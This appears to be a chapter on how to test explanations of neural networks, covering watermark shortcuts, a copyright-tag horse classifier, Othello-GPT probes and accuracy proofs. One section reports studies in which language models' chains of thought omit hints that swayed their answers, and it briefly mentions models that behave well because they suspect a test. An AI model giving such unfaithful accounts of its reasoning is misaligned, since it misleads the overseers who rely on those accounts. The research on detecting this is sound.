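An explanation of an error also predicts what would fix it. If the network wrongly diagnoses healthy people because of the watermark, a network trained on data in which the watermark is unrelated to the diagnosis shouldn't make that mistake.

Suppose the training data has 100 scans with pneumonia, 90 of them watermarked, and 100 healthy scans, 10 of them watermarked. The engineer adds a copy of every scan with the watermark erased if it was present and pasted in if it was absent. Each class now has 100 scans with the watermark and 100 without. But 90 pneumonia scans and only 10 healthy ones have a patch where the watermark was erased, so the patch has become a new shortcut.

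Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this problem for tasks in which an edit can't change the right answer. For example, erasing a watermark from an image of a diseased lung doesn't change the diagnosis. In the tennis racket task, they could add or remove the racket as well as the person, so they could spread the traces of editing more evenly between the classes. They tested the retrained classifiers only on unedited photographs, so that a classifier couldn't score well by recognising the edits. The retrained classifiers did better when the presence of a person no longer predicted a racket.

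Suppose the original pneumonia network wrongly flags 60 of 200 healthy scans with the watermark and 12 of 200 without it. If the retrained network flags 14 and 13, the repair has worked. The engineer should also retrain a control network with the same number of edits in another part of the scan. If the control network's false alarms fall just as far, the extra training images may have fixed the problem, and the watermark may not have caused it.

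A failed repair is harder to interpret because, as with ROAR, the new network may have switched to another cue.

### Correct predictions from wrong explanations

A correct prediction can come from a worthless explanation. Most small edits don't change the model's behaviour, so anyone who always predicts "no change" will usually be right. Two rival explanations can also make the same prediction.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example from translation into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and a certain neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men, which would not. Only new kinds of sentence can separate the two readings:

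| Person in the sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active |

Testing the explanation on a thousand more male doctors would add nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore want explanations to be falsifiable and predictive. Some test must be able to prove an explanation wrong, and people must be able to use it to predict what will happen under new conditions. They also want explanations to be reproducible. They rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and find that none meets all three standards.

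Their failing rating for attention patterns on prediction looks too harsh. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) successfully used attention patterns to predict behaviour. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which satisfies the first rule but not the second.

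Some models had attention heads that tracked whether closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones at any point, and these models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. For one type of head, this made the models follow the nesting rule less often, as expected. For the other type, it made them follow the rule more often, so those heads had been making the models less likely to follow the rule, even though models with such heads usually followed it.

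Li and colleagues consider such predictions valuable whether or not the pattern causes the behaviour. That is reasonable if the goal is only to forecast the behaviour, but anyone who removed the second type of head to weaken the nesting rule would strengthen it instead.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give reasons for its answer, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Unlike a saliency map, which can be wrong even when the network is sound, this explanation is one of the model's outputs. A false explanation is therefore a fault in the model even if the answer is right, so the answer and the explanation need separate tests.

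In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a widely used test that puts a cue in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. Researchers run a paired-input test, asking a question with and without the cue, then keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

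Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young later used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact figures depend on how mentions are classified, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

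Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be accurate about everything it includes. They sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance was close to 0.9 for a small Gemma model with 16 samples. They take this as a sign that many of the chains of thought that left out the hint were incomplete rather than false. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or visual marks.

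The 0.9 is not very reassuring, because it could arise even if most explanations omit the hint. If every sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, but someone who read a single explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Incomplete accounts do differ from false ones, but both fail a reader who needs to know about the hint.

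Results from planted hints may also not generalize to other influences. Karvonen and colleagues report that the training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) improved results by 35 percentage points with hints, but by only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

### Reporting preferences learned in training

The hint test asks only whether a model mentions one cue. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can say how much each of several factors matters. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing a condo. Each choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, with random weights between −100 and 100. The character preferred whichever option had the higher total

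w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where aᵢ is the option's value for attribute i and wᵢ is the weight.

In one study, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them the preference weights behind those choices. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it actually used, and asked the model in separate conversations to state them. The stated and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, gave answers that barely correlated with the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the result.

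A correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variance in the actual ones, so a model can be badly wrong about any one attribute. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about choices where the researchers had not trained in any preferences. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning a preference may also teach a model to describe it correctly, just as the Pando models learned to give false reasons.

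### Scoring explanations by how much they help

A broader test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's next answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair described real cases that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain.

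Five other language models acted as predictors. Each saw the first question, the model's answer and the second question, and predicted the model's answer to the second question with and without its explanation of the first. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the gain was 0.0955/0.275, or about 35%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

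Much of this gain doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across the five families, another model's explanations produced 88% to 95% of the original gain. One reason may be that predictors without an explanation expected the answer to change too often, and any sensible explanation might correct that.

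Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outsider lacks. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this when they trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. The outsider did as well as the model itself. The two results are compatible because Karvonen's outsider had learned from many examples of the model's behaviour, whereas Mayne's substitute explainers had only happened to give the same answer as the model to one question.

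### Helpful on average, misleading in particular cases

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it should have continued again under that principle, but it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

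These failures can occur even when explanations improve predictions on average. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of questions with five predictions each. At GPT-5.2's rates, about 3,625 of the 5,000 predictions are right without the explanations and about 4,100 with them. That is a net gain of about 475, even though all five predictors are wrong about 77 of the pairs. The average measures only how many more predictions the explanations corrected than spoiled, so it can't be used to identify which explanations were misleading.

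The label "highly misleading" may overstate the harm, because it includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without an explanation. Some models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, and no explanation of a single answer can fully predict that variation. But the average can hide subjects on which explanations do more harm than good. The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%. A hospital would need the figures for its own model and kind of question, and even those wouldn't show which explanations are misleading.

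### Predicting with interpretability tools

Karvonen and colleagues used the same kind of scoring for tools that read activations. They gave their predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and it estimated the chance that the edit would change a certain behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15.

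The predictor could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

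The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think the traces of those behaviours are easy to notice because nothing in the prompt accounts for them. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually part of the prompt, such as a parameter's name, and a tool that lists everything the model has read doesn't single out that cause.

The predictor was not allowed to run the edit or intervene on activations, because either would have nearly revealed the answer. In practice, anyone with access to the model could run the edit, so the tools matter most when no clean edit exists, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't mention it. If the tools fail on questions with checkable answers, that is evidence that they will also fail in these harder cases. It is not proof, because the cause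 in a harder case might be an unusual thought that the tools are better at detecting.

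## Three cases in which the cause was found

In three well-studied cases, researchers combined several tests and found out why a result had surprised them. In the first, a classifier of horse photographs was at fault. In the second, researchers studying a board-game model had started with the wrong expectation. In the third, two explanations of the same small networks were both incomplete.

### A classifier that relied on a copyright tag

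*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One is a neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The other is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that isn't a neural network. It describes local brightness patterns in several areas of the image as a long list of numbers, then computes a weighted sum of them.

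The network and the Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 81.60 and 80.45. A classifier scores 100 on this measure if it ranks every horse photograph above all the others. Over all 20 classes the network was clearly better, at 72.12 against 59.99.

The researchers then computed relevance maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. For a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's map highlighted both, but the Fisher vector map highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. The classifier might have been relying on the tag, or the method might have been favouring sharp lettering, as many saliency methods do. The network's map didn't highlight the tag, which is evidence against a faulty method, but only weak evidence because the two classifiers needed different versions of the method.

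Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through the dataset and found similar tags in about 20% of the horse photographs. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs came from Flickr, and the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge didn't notice the tags for many years. The test photographs had them too, so a high test score couldn't reveal the problem.

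Editing the photographs settled the question. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. The network's output and map hardly changed, so the edit hadn't spoiled the photograph in general. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

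Researchers call such a classifier a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Pfungst explained the performance in 1911. The horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, so it must have been responding to the questioner's posture. More correct answers would not have revealed this, just as more tagged photographs would not have exposed the classifier.

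It is unclear how much of the classifier's score came from the tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated the edits on example pictures and didn't report how many predictions changed across the dataset. The tag can't explain the whole score, since a classifier that used only the tag could find no more than about a fifth of the horses. SpRAy, their method for clustering relevance maps, sorted the horse maps into four groups. One highlighted a horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

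The researchers also had to guess why only one classifier learned to use the tag. They suggest that the Fisher vector design, which describes each area of the image separately, made a mark in a fixed position easy to exploit, and that the network had already learned to recognise many animals from ImageNet. But the network used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that the researchers added to make the pictures square. They missed this when inspecting the maps by eye and found it only with SpRAy. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

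### The wrong labels for an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as "D3, E3", without the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, the move it gave the highest probability was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

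To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but never below 25.4% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially non-linear, which was surprising because many researchers expect networks to store information linearly.

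*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises another possibility, that the non-linear probe computed the board rather than the model. The random network makes this less likely, since the same kind of probe couldn't work out the board from just any trace of the moves. But the trained model might still have given the probe more useful information to combine.

Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the model used the information. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most probable moves, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation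 of the board, but it doesn't show that the representation has to be non-linear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their linear probes looked for "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the discs of the player whose turn it is. The table shows the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got right:

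| Probe | First layer tested | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

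c = m × t

A linear probe on m and t can only compute am + bt + k. Its outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2k, and so do its outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the correct colours add up to 2 in the first pair and −2 in the second, so no choice of a, b and k works. A non-linear probe can compute the colour by multiplying m by t.

This also fits the 75% accuracy of the linear probes for black and white. Roughly half the squares are empty over an average game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time.

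The new labels also gave a simpler way to control the model. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier non-linear method. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11. They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, as expected if the model tracks "mine" and "yours".

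The mistake was to assume that the model represented each piece as black or white, as a spectator would. Neither the model nor the probes had malfunctioned. The linear probes correctly showed that black and white were not linearly readable, and Nanda and colleagues write that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. The non-linear probe's high accuracy made the mistake harder to notice, because a probe that can convert another representation into colors succeeds whichever one the model uses.

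A baseline that used no model might have raised suspicions sooner. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted each square from a summary of the moves, such as who had played there and how long ago, without working out which discs had changed colour. This baseline was 80% accurate for black and white, compared with 74% for Garg's linear probe. The probe's score was therefore no evidence that the model kept track of discs changing colour. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%.

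It is less clear how the model gets from the board to its next move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Even then, editing the board changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The model may therefore use both the board and a simpler rule.

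### Two explanations of the same networks

The next dispute concerns networks that combine rearrangements. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the single one that has the same effect as doing both. With three cards, for example, swapping the first two and then the last two has the same effect as moving the first card to the end. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group, and call combining two of them multiplication. Most of the research used five cards, which have 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible pairs. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to answer perfectly.

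Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. In the three-card case, a rearrangement a can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix ρ(a) of zeros and ones that shows where each card goes. The algorithm multiplies the matrices for the two rearrangements a and b, then gives each possible answer c the score

trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Here it counts the cards that c puts in the right place, so it is highest for the correct answer.

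In a network trained on five cards, scores of this kind from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the components necessary for the algorithm ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did not reduce it and often improved it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and network design but concluded instead that neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets. One such set contains all the rearrangements that move the first card to third place. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the card in place 1 to place p, and the second moves the card in place q to place 3. Doing both moves the first card to third place exactly when p = q. One neuron can compute ReLU(p − q) and another ReLU(q − p). If their sum is positive, p and q differ, and the network can rule out every answer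 that moves the first card to third place.

Three cards need nine such tests, one for each combination of starting place and final place. Suppose each test with a positive sum gives one vote to every answer that it doesn't rule out. The two algorithms then score the six possible answers as follows:

| Answer | How many there are | Matrix score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every card in the right place | 1 | 3 | 6 |
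| One card in the right place | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No card in the right place | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The votes always equal the matrix score plus 3, so in this simplified version no amount of data about the network's answers could show which algorithm it uses. The same is true of the competing explanations of the XOR networks.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLUs multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had shown that the two inputs to a neuron cancel when they should, but this is true for many choices of weights. With some of those weights, the inputs also nearly cancel when they shouldn't, and the network would perform badly.

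In the new explanation, the matrices move a small set of points onto one another. The points can be the corners of a tetrahedron for four cards, or five evenly spaced points in four dimensions for five cards. A complete circuit has neurons for every ordered pair of points, so it needs at least 5² = 25 neurons for five cards. Together, these neurons give each answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the correct one, as in the table.

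A neuron's weights on one of its inputs fit this description exactly when they fit both of the earlier ones, so the two papers had each found part of the same structure. Researchers had also been puzzled that two sets of 4 × 4 matrices would both work for five cards, but networks learn one much more often. The new explanation accounts for this, because under it the less common set needs at least ten points, and therefore 10² = 100 neurons.

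Interventions had not settled the dispute. Stander and colleagues had tested their coset explanation with a series of interventions, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the explanation couldn't describe, and the results were again consistent with it, so passing the tests was weak evidence for the explanation.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

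Wu and colleagues instead tested how much each explanation helps to prove about a network. They wrote programs called verifiers, which take a network's weights and an explanation and return a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lead to a low bound but never to an incorrect one. The verifier works in four steps:

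1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each question, find the idealised network's margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's margin could be smaller.
4. Count the questions for which the margin from step 2 exceeds the possible loss from step 3.

Suppose the idealised network gives the correct answer a score of 10 and the highest-scoring wrong answer a score of 6, a margin of 4. If the real network's margin can be at most 3 smaller, the real network must be right. If it could be 5 smaller, the verifier can't count the question as answered correctly, even if the real network does get it right.

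Running a network on all 14,400 questions also proves its exact accuracy, without any explanation. A proof that uses an explanation should take less computation. According to Wu and colleagues' explanation, the margin is the same for every question, so one run of the idealised network is enough for step 2. With m neurons and n rearrangements, the computation for the whole proof grows in proportion to mn² instead of mn³. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs partly because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

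The researchers trained 100 networks on five cards. Running every question took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and proved an average accuracy of 100%. The verifier based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and proved an average of 50.4%. The verifier based on cosets proved 0% for every network.

The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. In 45 of them, Wu and colleagues found departures from their explanation, such as missing pairs of points, and the verifier proved almost nothing. For the other 55, the average bound was 91.7%. The failed proofs led the researchers to look for this difference. Checking only for the neuron properties that the two earlier papers described would not have revealed it, because all the networks had those properties.

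A tight bound that takes little compute to verify is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is only weak evidence against one. The verifier has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open, and it may be more pessimistic than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of the coset verifier, so its bound of 0% doesn't show that the coset explanation is false. They also don't claim to understand the networks that didn't fit their own explanation, although those networks answer every question correctly.

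### The cost of accuracy proofs

Running every possible input is easy with 14,400 questions but impossible for a chest X-ray classifier or a language model, so a useful proof for those networks has to be much shorter than an exhaustive check. The approach began with very small networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied it to one-layer transformers that find the largest of several numbers. These proofs saved computing time, but researchers had to write a new one by hand for each task and kind of network.

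*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it rewrites the activations of many layers at once using a single dictionary. The proof follows the crosscoder's version of the activations through the network and keeps track of how far the real activations could be from it. If ε is the largest possible error, then at layer l

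ε_l ≤ K_l × ε_(l−1) + δ_l

where K_l is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and δ_l is the new error that the layer adds. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 1, the limit grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 over four layers, and reaches 255 after eight. The real error may be far smaller, but the proof has to allow for the worst case, and a limit that large will usually exceed the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones.

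The paper, published in June 2026, tested crosscoders mainly on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. It obtained informative bounds within single MLP layers but none for the whole model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests estimating the typical error instead of the worst possible one. This might make the method practical for larger models, but the result would be an estimate of accuracy, not a proof.
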